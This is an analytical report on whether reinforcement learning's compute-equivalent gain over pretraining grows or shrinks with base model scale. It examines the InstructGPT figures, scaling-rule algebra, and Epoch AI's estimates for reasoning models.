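# Whether the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning grows or shrinks with base model scale

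## How reinforcement learning is valued in units of pretraining compute

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stage of training in which a large language model attempts tasks, receives a grade for each attempt, and is updated to make highly graded attempts more likely. It follows pretraining, a much longer stage in which the model learns to predict text. Both stages improve the model, so researchers often value RL by asking how much extra pretraining would have brought the same improvement. They express the answer as a multiple. For example, RL might improve a model as much as using ten times the pretraining compute would.

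### The stages of training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Pretraining adjusts the parameters using an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) came in several sizes, up to 175 billion parameters (175B), each trained on 300 billion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but often fails to do what a user wants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked the 175B model what a list in a short program was for, and it produced four multiple-choice options instead of an answer.

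Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model still learns to predict text, but now from a small set of worked examples of good responses. RL then trains the model on grades instead of examples, and the grades have two common sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank the model's responses, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict the rankings. Its predictions serve as the grades. In mathematics and programming, where answers can often be checked automatically, a program can grade a response by comparing its final number with the known solution or running its code against tests. Developers use this second method to train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

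Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, that the computers carry out. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. In the paper's example, an NVIDIA A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Training the largest GPT-3 model took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take a single A100 at that speed more than thirty years (own arithmetic).

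Scores on mathematics and code tests are labelled by the number of attempts allowed. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is. If a model solves a problem on 5% of independent attempts, its pass@10 on that problem is about 40% and its pass@100 is above 99% (own arithmetic).

### A common unit for unlike improvements

By 2023 there were dozens of ways to improve a model after pretraining, but their inventors reported the benefits on different tests. This made it hard to tell whether ten more points on a mathematics benchmark was a bigger advance than ten more points on a multiple-choice knowledge test or a 10% reduction in a model's error at predicting text. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting all such gains into training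 compute, because earlier research on "scaling laws" had found a strong relationship between a model's training compute and its capability.

Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain, and they calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, making the best use of that budget, and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model with the same compute C and the enhancement.
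3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*, again making the best use of the budget.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The quantity C′ is the enhanced model's effective compute, E, and the multiple is E/C. If f(C) is the score that base models reach with compute C, then E = f⁻¹(p*), the compute at which the base models' curve reaches the enhanced model's score, p*.

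In a hypothetical model family, base models gain 10 percentage points on a test with every tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and the model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40% before RL and 47% after. The 7-point gain is seven tenths of what a tenfold increase brings, so RL is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^0.7, or about 5, which gives an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a tenfold increase brought only 2 points on another test, the same 7-point gain from RL would be equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^3.5, or roughly 3,200. The multiple is higher only because additional pretraining compute improves the score less on the second test. Davidson and colleagues likewise warn that a high figure may only mean that additional compute is a poor way to improve on that benchmark.

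This kind of conversion has been applied to a method of training a "verifier" in which people check every step of the reasoning in mathematical solutions. A verifier is a model that picks the best of several solutions. The method added about 8 points. Without it, a model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute scored 20 points higher than the smaller model, so the method's gain was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

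In most cases, though, they had too few data points to draw a curve, so they used a shortcut. If a small model with the enhancement beats a larger one without it, the multiple must be at least the ratio of their pretraining compute. This gives a lower bound, but the selection favored high values, since they kept the highest ratio from each benchmark unless they had a specific reason to reject it.

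### The survey of 2023

Davidson and colleagues used published results, rather than new experiments, to assess about fourteen enhancements, ranging from clever prompts to programs that turn a model into an agent. Where the data allowed, they calculated the multiple of pretraining compute that would give the same improvement. Most multiples were above 5 and many were above 20. The enhancements typically required one-time compute below 1% of that used in pretraining, and sometimes below 0.01%, although several greatly increased the compute needed for every later use of the model.

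| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each use, against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on some benchmarks | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
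| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science and engineering, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that the model wrote and a program checked | over 22 on a coding benchmark | about 0.04% | unchanged |
| InstructGPT (SFT, then RLHF) | over 3,900 on following instructions, over 130 on some other benchmarks, none on many | about 0.31% | unchanged |

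Individual entries are shaky. For step-by-step prompting, the figure of over 9 came from a family of models whose largest member had seen too little text for its size, which made scaling look weaker than it is. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with another family, on mostly different tasks, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. (On the eighth the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the calculation broke down.)

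The coding puzzle study is the survey's closest example to RL with automatically checked answers. A model wrote puzzles and proposed solutions, an interpreter ran the solutions, the model trained on the ones that worked, and the cycle repeated. This is fine-tuning on filtered attempts, not RL, but the training signal also comes from automatic checks. At pass@100, the smallest model gained more from this method than from a 22-fold increase in pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues note that the multiple is significantly bigger at pass@10, so the multiple for the same method, models and problems depends on how many attempts the test allows.

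A year after the survey, Heim and Koessler cited it for a compute-equivalent gain of 5 to 20 times. They estimated that fine-tuning usually uses around 1% as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. They recommended that regulators count only pretraining compute, partly because the rest was so small. Estimates from 2025 also use compute-equivalent gain for reasoning models.

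### The InstructGPT entry

InstructGPT is the survey's main case of RL and has the largest figure in its summary table. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example responses to some 13,000 prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these responses. For a second dataset of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a 6B reward model to predict the rankings. In the RL stage, the fine-tuned model answered prompts, the reward model graded the answers, and a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, adjusted the model to earn higher grades over 256,000 attempts. The main version also mixed ordinary pretraining text into this stage, because performance on public benchmarks fell without it. The researchers ran the whole procedure on three sizes of GPT-3 (1.3B, 6B and 175B), with the same reward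 model and the same number of attempts each time.

The contractors preferred the responses of the tuned 1.3B model to those of the untuned 175B model. Every size of GPT-3 was trained on the same number of tokens, so pretraining compute is proportional to the number of parameters. The larger model therefore used about 135 times as much (175 divided by 1.3), which Davidson and colleagues round to 130. Since the tuned model was still preferred, its multiple is above 130 by the shortcut.

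Davidson and colleagues got the figure of 3,900 by multiplying two estimates, not from a direct comparison of this kind. They used how often the contractors preferred each version to a fixed baseline. By that measure, SFT improved on a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than a thirtyfold increase in model size did, and RLHF improved on SFT by more than a 130-fold increase did. Of the resulting 30 × 130 = 3,900, RL therefore accounts for the factor of 130 and SFT on the worked examples for the factor of 30.

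Multiplying the factors is valid only if a gain measured within the size range of real GPT-3 models also holds far above it. A 1.3B model with 3,900 times the pretraining compute, on the same quantity of text, would have about 5 trillion parameters (own arithmetic). The largest GPT-3 had 175 billion, and no untuned model near 5 trillion was available for comparison. The survey's best-known number therefore assumes that the multiple does not change with scale, which the survey leaves as an open question. The survey also expresses doubt that combined gains generally equal the product of the separate ones, and predicts a much lower true total. It calls the preference measure "overly optimistic", since this kind of RL trains directly for human preference.

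The entry's second figure, over 130 on some other benchmarks, avoids the multiplication. It rests on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and on two tests of summarising, one with news articles and one with posts from Reddit. On all three the tuned 1.3B model did better than the untuned 175B model. But these are tests on which untuned GPT-3 hardly improves with size. On news summaries its scores at the three sizes were 0.182, 0.197 and 0.196, where the small tuned model reached 0.214. (The results table in Ouyang and colleagues has identical rows for the two summarising tests, possibly by mistake, so they may amount to one piece of evidence.)

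On TruthfulQA, counting only answers that are both true and informative, the tuned 1.3B model scored 0.285, compared with 0.193 for the untuned 1.3B model and 0.251 for the untuned 175B model. Counting all true answers, it scored 0.297, above the untuned 175B model's 0.284 but below the untuned 1.3B model's 0.312. The shortcut would value the tuning at more than 130 times the pretraining compute even on this second measure, where tuning slightly lowered the score. The unit only makes sense where more pretraining reliably raises the score.

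Tuning brought no gain on many other benchmarks and a loss on some. The clearest example of a loss is DROP, a test of reasoning over paragraphs of text. Without solved examples in the prompt, the 175B model's score fell from 27.5 to 15.2 after tuning, below the untuned 1.3B model's 17.7. The reasoning that gives a multiple of "over 130" gives less than 1/130 on this test (own arithmetic). With solved examples in the prompt, the loss was much smaller, from 35.3 to 33.3. Because the results vary this much, a single multiple for RLHF means very little unless the test is named.

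The tuning took very little compute compared with pretraining. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the two tuning stages together used about 0.31% as much. Ouyang and colleagues report a higher figure for RL alone, 60 petaflop/s-days against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, or about 1.6% (own arithmetic). A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second, kept up for a day. Part of the gap probably comes from the pretraining text that Ouyang and colleagues mixed in, at eight examples for every graded attempt, which the lower estimate leaves out.

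### The dependence on scale

Davidson and colleagues computed each gain at the scale used in the paper that introduced the enhancement, and declined to extrapolate to larger models. They wrote that an enhancement's benefit might rise or fall with scale, and that it was unclear how the compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute. They noted that this uncertainty also affects how the gain is defined. It can be defined as how much more compute a plain model needs to match an enhanced one, or as how much less compute an enhanced model can use and still match a plain one. These definitions give the same answer only if the multiple is the same at every scale. They wanted controlled experiments with one family of models, a wide range of sizes, and tests fixed in advance.

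The InstructGPT results cover three model sizes but don't show whether the compute-equivalent gain grows or shrinks with scale. The tuned 1.3B model could be compared with a much larger untuned model, but there was no such model for the tuned 175B model. The same problem arises with the largest models of any period, whose compute-equivalent gain people most want to know.

Suppose RL makes a base model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP as good as one pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a multiple of ten. If a developer then applies RL to a base model pretrained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the multiple might still be ten, which would make the result as good as 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining alone. The multiple might also be smaller for the larger base model, or larger if stronger base models get more out of RL.

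## What it means for the gain to be multiplicative or additive

To predict the multiple for a larger base model, we need a rule for how effective compute changes as base models grow. Several simple rules give a multiple of ten at 10²⁴ FLOP, but their predictions diverge quickly at larger scales.

### Effective compute as a function of scale

Let g(C) be the score that base models reach with pretraining compute C, and h(C) the score of the same models after RL. Effective compute is then

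E(C) = g⁻¹(h(C)).

This is the earlier definition with the scores written as functions of C, so the multiple, E(C)/C, can vary with C. The definition works only if g keeps rising and some base model, real or extrapolated, scores as high as h(C). It also treats h as a function of C alone, which assumes a rule for how much RL each base model gets.

On the multiplicative reading, RL multiplies pretraining compute by the same factor at every scale, for instance E = 10C. On the additive reading, RL is worth a fixed quantity of extra pretraining, for instance E = C + 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A third possibility is that effective compute grows faster than the base, for instance in proportion to C^1.1. With the constant in the third rule chosen to fit, all three give a multiple of ten at 10²⁴ FLOP (own arithmetic):

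| Rule for effective compute | Multiple at 10²⁴ FLOP | at 10²⁵ | at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 10C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| E = C + 9 × 10²⁴ | 10 | 1.9 | 1.09 |
| E proportional to C^1.1 | 10 | 12.6 | 15.8 |

A developer with a base model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP could match the gain from RL by pretraining with 9% more compute under the second rule, but would need almost sixteen times the compute under the third.

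The multiple can fall even if the additive reading is wrong. If E were proportional to C^0.9, the multiple would fall from 10 to 7.9 to 6.3, but RL would still be worth far more extra compute on the largest base than on the smallest, about 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP against 9 × 10²⁴. The claim that the multiple shrinks is therefore weaker than the claim that RL is worth a fixed amount of pretraining, and evidence for the first may not support the second.

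Other rules behave differently at low and high compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper, considers an extreme case for algorithmic progress in general. Better algorithms raise capability proportionally only while training compute, T, exceeds the level of the algorithms, A. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become. For a given algorithm, the multiple in this model rises with compute until T reaches A and is constant from then on.

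When the multiple varies with scale, the two definitions of the gain that Davidson and colleagues distinguished give different values. Under the additive rule, for example, the gain from RL at 10²⁵ FLOP can correctly be described as a factor of either 1.9 or ten. Adding RL to a base model of 10²⁵ FLOP is equivalent to multiplying its compute by 1.9, but a base model of 10²⁴ FLOP with RL matches a 10²⁵ FLOP model without it, which is a factor of ten.

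### The slope test

Suppose both scores are straight lines when plotted against the logarithm of compute (to base 10 here):

g(C) = a + b log C

h(C) = a′ + b′ log C

Effective compute is the value of E at which g(E) = h(C), so

log E = (a′ − a)/b + (b′/b) log C.

Subtracting log C from both sides gives the multiple:

log(E/C) = (a′ − a)/b + (b′/b − 1) log C.

The last term determines whether the multiple changes with scale. If the lines are parallel, b′ = b, so the term vanishes and the multiple is the same at every scale. If the line with RL is steeper, the multiple grows as a power of C, and if it is shallower, the multiple falls. We can't tell which of these holds from the gap between the lines at any one scale.

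The three rules look like this on a hypothetical test where base models gain 10 points per tenfold increase in compute (own arithmetic):

| Score | at 10²⁴ FLOP | at 10²⁵ | at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| After RL, if E = 10C | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| After RL, if E = C + 9 × 10²⁴ | 40% | 42.8% | 50.4% |
| After RL, if E is proportional to C^1.1 | 40% | 51% | 62% |

The additive rule should be easy to spot, because under it RL almost stops helping within two tenfold increases in compute. The RL models' scores rise slowly at first and then merge with those of the base models, rather than following a straight line. Telling a constant multiple from a growing one is much harder. Their predicted scores differ by one point at 10²⁵ FLOP and two points at 10²⁶, while a score near 50% on a 500-question test has a standard error of about two points from chance alone.

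Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, draws the same contrast in an essay on software progress. In the usual picture, a better algorithm shifts the whole line of capability against log compute to the left by a fixed distance, so effective compute is actual compute times a single efficiency gain. Epoch AI points out that this assumes the old and new lines are parallel. An innovation could also steepen the line, making the efficiency gain larger for bigger training runs, or it could flatten or bend the line.

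The essay also describes a case where the idea of effective compute starts to fail. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. If the largest existing model used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets smaller models approach its performance with much less compute, but it doesn't help anyone exceed that performance with 10²⁵ FLOP. So distillation can multiply effective compute by a large factor for small students and still give no gain at the teacher's scale.

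Forecasters usually assume the parallel case, where the gain is the same multiple of compute at every scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) represents progress in algorithms and data by one coefficient, which works like a constant multiplier on pretraining compute. It notes that the multiplier would rise with compute if the exponent of the scaling law changed. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score and modelled it as k log F + b, where F is training compute. A method that raises b is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale, while a method that raises k is worth more at larger scales. They assumed that k stays fixed because they didn't have enough frontier models at widely different scales to test it.

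Their results also suggest that even one slope is hard to measure. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. Depending on which value they used, a year of progress in algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 5, 4 or 20. The slope test on RL requires two slopes, one from before RL and one from after, and the result depends on their ratio.

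### Gains in points and gains in compute

In the table of scores, the multiplicative rule adds exactly 10 points at every scale, which readers could mistake for an additive gain. Because the score rises in a straight line with log compute, a constant gain in points is a constant multiple of compute. A base model needs ten times as much compute to gain 10 points without RL, which means 9 × 10²⁴ extra FLOP at the smallest scale and 9 × 10²⁶ at the largest.

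The additive reading treats RL as equivalent to adding a fixed amount of compute, so its gain on the same test falls from 10 points to 2.8 and then 0.4 as the base model grows. A paper reporting that RL adds about as many points to large models as to small ones is therefore evidence against the additive reading, provided the base score is close to a straight line over that range.

### Tests with a ceiling

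The base line is often not straight. No model can score above 100%, so the line must flatten eventually, and Epoch AI notes that a straight line makes little sense for raw benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues instead use an S-shaped logistic curve to link capability to the score on each benchmark. Scores on this curve start near zero, rise fastest around 50% and level off near the top.

A logistic curve becomes a straight line if each score p is converted into its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose base models gain one logit with every tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The value of a gain then depends heavily on where it starts (own arithmetic):

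| Score before RL | Score after RL | Gain in points | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 85% | 90% | 5 | 2.9 |
| 85% | 95% | 10 | 16 |

Going from 85% to 90% is half the gain in points of going from 50% to 60%, but it is a larger compute multiple because base models improve so slowly near 100%. If the multiple is ten at every scale, RL takes a model from 5% to about 12.5%, from 50% to 73%, and from 95% to 98%, so the gain rises from 7.5 points to 23 and then falls to 3. Point gains that shrink on a nearly saturated test, or grow on a very hard one, are therefore no evidence that the multiple is doing the same.

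Small errors in the score also change estimates near the ceiling a lot. If the 95% score in the last row were really 94% or 96%, the multiple would be 10 or 28 instead of 16. The same one-point error around 60% in the first row would only move the multiple between 2.3 and 2.8. Ho and colleagues mention that errors in a benchmark can hold scores below 100%. If faulty answers made 96% the highest possible score, and the curve otherwise kept its slope, the step from 85% to 95% would correspond to a multiple of more than 300 (own arithmetic).

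### Rescaled scores and complements

Converting percentages into logits changed the size of every gain above but none of the compute multiples. The multiples stay the same under any rescaling that keeps scores in the same order, because a base model matches the RL model's rescaled score at the same compute at which it matches the original score. In symbols, if φ is any increasing function, φ(g(E)) = φ(h(C)) has the same solution E as g(E) = h(C).

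This is an advantage over asking whether pretraining and RL are complements, because the answer to that question depends on the units of the score. Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one raises the benefit of adding the other, which here would mean that RL adds more to the score of a larger base model. In the logistic example with a constant multiple of ten, RL adds more points to a base score of 50% than to one of 5% or 95%. Measured in points, then, pretraining and RL are complements for weak base models and the opposite for strong ones. Measured in logits, they are neither, since RL always adds one logit. The claim that they are complements therefore doesn't by itself imply a growing multiple.

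Rescaling a measurement leaves the compute multiple unchanged, but switching from pass@1 to pass@100 changes the measurement itself. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem on half its attempts. At pass@100, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores close to 100%. Pass@100 is therefore not a function of pass@1, so switching between them can change both the multiple and whether it grows with scale.

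### An earlier multiplicative law for fine-tuning

The words "multiplicative" and "additive" already had a meaning in research on fine-tuning, and it is easy to confuse with the one used here. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, studied how a model's loss (its error at predicting text, so lower is better) depends jointly on the amount of fine-tuning data, D, and on another quantity, X, such as the size of the model. They compared two formulas:

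- multiplicative: loss = A/(X^α D^β) + L₀
- additive: loss = A/X^α + B/D^β + L₀

L₀ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of 1 to 16 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on translation and summarisation, and tested each formula on results left out of the fit. When X was model size, the multiplicative formula was somewhat more accurate, with an average error of 0.0048 on English–German translation, against 0.0079 for the additive one. When X was the amount of pretraining text, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.0068 and 0.0069. They say the formulas perform similarly, and chose the multiplicative one for its slightly lower error on average.

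The multiplicative formula multiplies terms in the loss, and it implies that doubling the fine-tuning data lowers the loss as much as enlarging the model by a factor of 2^(β/α), whatever the model's original size (own derivation). All the model sizes were pretrained on the same text, so the doubling is also equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by a roughly constant factor.

Under the additive formula, extra fine-tuning data cuts the loss by the same amount at every model size, while each tenfold increase in model size cuts it by less than the one before. Suppose the model-size term is 0.4 for a small model, 0.2 for one ten times as large and 0.1 for one a hundred times as large, and that the extra data always removes 0.1. For the small model, the data lowers the loss as much as making the model 2.6 times as large. For the middle one, the equivalent factor is 10, and for the large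 one no increase in size is enough, because the term would have to fall to zero (own arithmetic). A law that is additive in loss therefore implies a multiple that grows with model size, whereas a gain that is additive in compute implies one that shrinks.

The study is weak evidence about RL. All the training used worked examples from two kinds of task, and the predictions for the 16B models were far off in some settings. The formulas also predict an infinite loss when there is no fine-tuning data, so they work for comparing different amounts of fine-tuning, but not for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base.

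### A measured case from pretraining

The best measurements of how a multiple changes with scale come from improvements to pretraining. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced the usual single figure for compute-equivalent gain with a function of compute. Their function uses the compute of the older method, whereas E(C)/C uses the compute of the newer one.

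They began with a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and swapped out one component at a time. The gains were modest: 1.17 times for a newer activation function, 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word positions, up to 1.87 for changes to normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range), and 1.67 for a better optimiser. The gains also did not multiply. Undoing four later improvements at once reduced compute efficiency by a factor of 1.33, where the separate estimates predicted 3.55. Figures like the 3,900 for InstructGPT, which is the product of two separate estimates, may be too high for the same reason.

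Next, they trained families of models with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters to see whether the gains changed with scale. A family with the four improvements and a family without them had almost the same slope. By contrast, the Transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, which processes text one token at a time, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a loss 3.4 above the irreducible minimum, and 29 times the Transformer's compute to reach a loss 2.5 above it.

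This is the slope test applied to loss. Above the minimum, loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, so both are straight lines on logarithmic scales for loss and compute. The ratio of the slopes is about 1.39, so the Transformer's effective compute, in LSTM terms, is proportional to C^1.39. The multiple therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute (own arithmetic), much faster than in the hypothetical third rule.

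Even the "constant" multiples may not be exactly constant. The slopes were 0.093 with the four improvements and 0.089 without them. Taken at face value, that difference would double the multiple over seven tenfold increases in compute (own arithmetic), but the change would be too small to notice in an experiment that covers only one or two.

A multiple can also fall and then rise. In 2020 researchers recommended spending most additional pretraining compute on larger models, and in 2022 another group showed that it is better to increase model size and training text equally. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the benefit of switching to the later rule. It gives a multiple of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹ and 3.4 at 10²² (own arithmetic). Someone who measured the multiple only at the first two scales would have concluded that the benefit was disappearing.

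### How far the precedent reaches

The fitted curves follow the data closely, which is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows within the range of the experiments. The larger claim that most progress in pretraining came from improvements of this kind relies on extending those curves far beyond that range. GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a total gain of 3,360 times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. With the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would fall to 485 times if the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller, and rise to 35,860 times if it were 25% larger.

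Epoch AI made the same complaint about an earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. It added that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale, so slopes measured on tiny models may not hold for larger ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the evidence for a bias toward large scales conclusive, which seems too strong given these ranges. It also suggests that the bias may partly reflect selection, since researchers may have found methods that work well at large scale because they were scaling up at the time.

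Tuning is another weakness, and it matters for RL too. Researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that more careful tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's slope. If an experimenter tunes one method well at all sizes and the other only at small sizes, the first method's advantage will appear to grow with size.

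Testing at one model size can't settle the question, however careful the tuning. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) divided improvements into "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent" ones. His team tested several on a model of 165 million parameters and found that three of the compute-independent ones together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. They contrasted this with 10 to 50 times for the Transformer at large scale. But the compute-independent class covers benefits that appear in small models and then "continue or accelerate" with scale, so it could include an improvement whose multiple grows.

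None of this work measured RL. Gundlach and colleagues leave it out and say that it might have its own scale-dependent effects. Forethought's essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) finds no work that gives a clean function from compute to compute-equivalent gain for RL with automatically checked answers, though such a function now exists for pretraining loss. The pretraining work still provides a method that can be applied to RL and proves that a multiple can grow with scale.

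### The choice of baseline

Gundlach and colleagues also found that whether progress appears to speed up depends on what one compares it with. They consider a series of Transformers trained with more compute each year and built as mixtures of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Compared with LSTMs, the multiple for these models grows by about 63% a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, they put it at a constant 2, so it doesn't grow at all. (The constant 2 is their reading of other people's results. Forethought cites later studies with gains of 7 and 20 times that increase with compute.)

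The same thing can happen with RL, because it usually comes after supervised fine-tuning. Suppose SFT follows the third rule, with effective compute proportional to C^1.1 and a multiple of ten at 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose also that, at every scale, RL improves a fine-tuned model as much as tripling its pretraining compute would. The multiple for RL is then 3 at all three scales when measured against fine-tuned models. Measured against base models, the multiple for SFT and RL together is about 33, 42 and 53 (own arithmetic). A researcher who compared against base models and attributed the whole gain to RL would report a growing multiple, even though all of the growth came from SFT.

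## The view that the multiple is about the same at every scale

Anyone who says that RL is worth "about ten times the pretraining compute" without naming a base model is assuming that the multiple hardly depends on scale. There is a decent case for this. Estimates for reasoning models from two developers are close, RL added no more to a larger model than to a smaller one in a controlled experiment, and several improvements to pretraining have nearly constant multiples. A constant is also the simplest rule, since one good measurement is enough to determine it.

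### Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and probably built it on GPT-4o. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match it:

1. Collect the training compute and benchmark scores of one developer's models, such as the GPT series.
2. Fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, that gives the expected score for each amount of pretraining compute.
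3. Find the point on the curve with the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Divide that compute by the compute of the non-reasoning counterpart, here GPT-4o.

The fitted curve plays the part of g, the base models' score as a function of compute. If it is a logistic curve whose logit rises by β with every tenfold increase in compute, and GPT-4o lies on it, the multiple is given by

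log(E/C) = (logit p* − logit p)/β,

where p is GPT-4o's score and p* is the reasoning model's (own derivation). The result therefore depends on two scores and one slope.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, the multiple for o1 at its "high" setting was about 9. Epoch AI repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and with other OpenAI reasoning models. Anthropic was the only other developer with enough data, so Epoch AI also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model is the older one with reasoning training added. The results for both developers fell between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

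If this is right, reasoning training produced a large gain for the compute it used. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. For DeepSeek-R1, whose developer has disclosed more than most, Epoch AI cites an estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for RL, about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model.

Uncertainty about how steeply accuracy rises with compute may explain part of the wide range of 1 to 100. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, used models from many developers and put the slope on GPQA Diamond at around 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. At that slope, a 24-point gain corresponds to a multiple of 100, but if the slope is twice as steep, the multiple is only 10 (own arithmetic).

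Epoch AI also warns that its method may underestimate the multiple because it ignores other algorithmic progress. Newer models in a family usually have better pretraining methods as well as more compute. Attributing all of their improvement to compute makes the curve of performance against compute too steep, so the gain from reasoning translates into too small a multiple.

The multiple also varies a lot between tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, it was four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. On about 10% of the benchmarks where Epoch AI could compare pairs of models, reasoning brought essentially no improvement, so the multiple was about one. If effective compute grew in proportion to C^1.1, a tenfold increase in C would raise the multiple by only 26%, which would be detectable only if the same test were used at every scale.

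### How much of the gain comes from longer thinking

A reasoning model scores higher partly because it writes more before it answers, so the multiple of 10 does not measure the effect of RL alone. Epoch AI roughly separated the two effects using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without "extended thinking". It divided the multiple for each version with extended thinking by the multiple for the version without, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Since the two contributions multiply, a total of 10 would mean about 3.2 from each (this report's calculation).

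The share of the gain credited to training may still be too high, because some of it comes from longer answers. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking increases the output by another 10 to 20 times, and larger thinking budgets tend to give larger multiples. A fair test of whether the multiple depends on base scale would have to hold the amount of thinking fixed, or at least report it.

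### Two families at almost the same scale

Agreement between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is evidence for a constant multiple only if the base models differ in scale, and they don't seem to differ much. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference of about 6%.

Suppose the multiple is exactly 10 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For GPT-4o, it would then be 10 under the multiplicative reading, 9.5 under the additive reading, and about 10.05 under growth in proportion to C^1.1 (this report's arithmetic). All three values fit a central estimate of "around 10", and they would still fit if the range around it narrowed from a factor of 10 either way to about 25% either way.

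The compute figures are uncertain because neither developer published enough to calculate them directly. Epoch AI instead inferred them from benchmark scores, using sigmoids fitted to models with known compute. When it tested this method on such models, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If one figure were too high by that factor and the other too low, the true scales would differ almost fivefold (own arithmetic).

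Claude 3.7 Sonnet offers a partial check, because its figure of 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is based on what Anthropic has said about cost. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. A note on Simon Willison's blog relays a statement from Anthropic that the model would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore is unlikely to have used more than about three times as much compute as GPT-4o, assuming the GPT-4o figure is about right.

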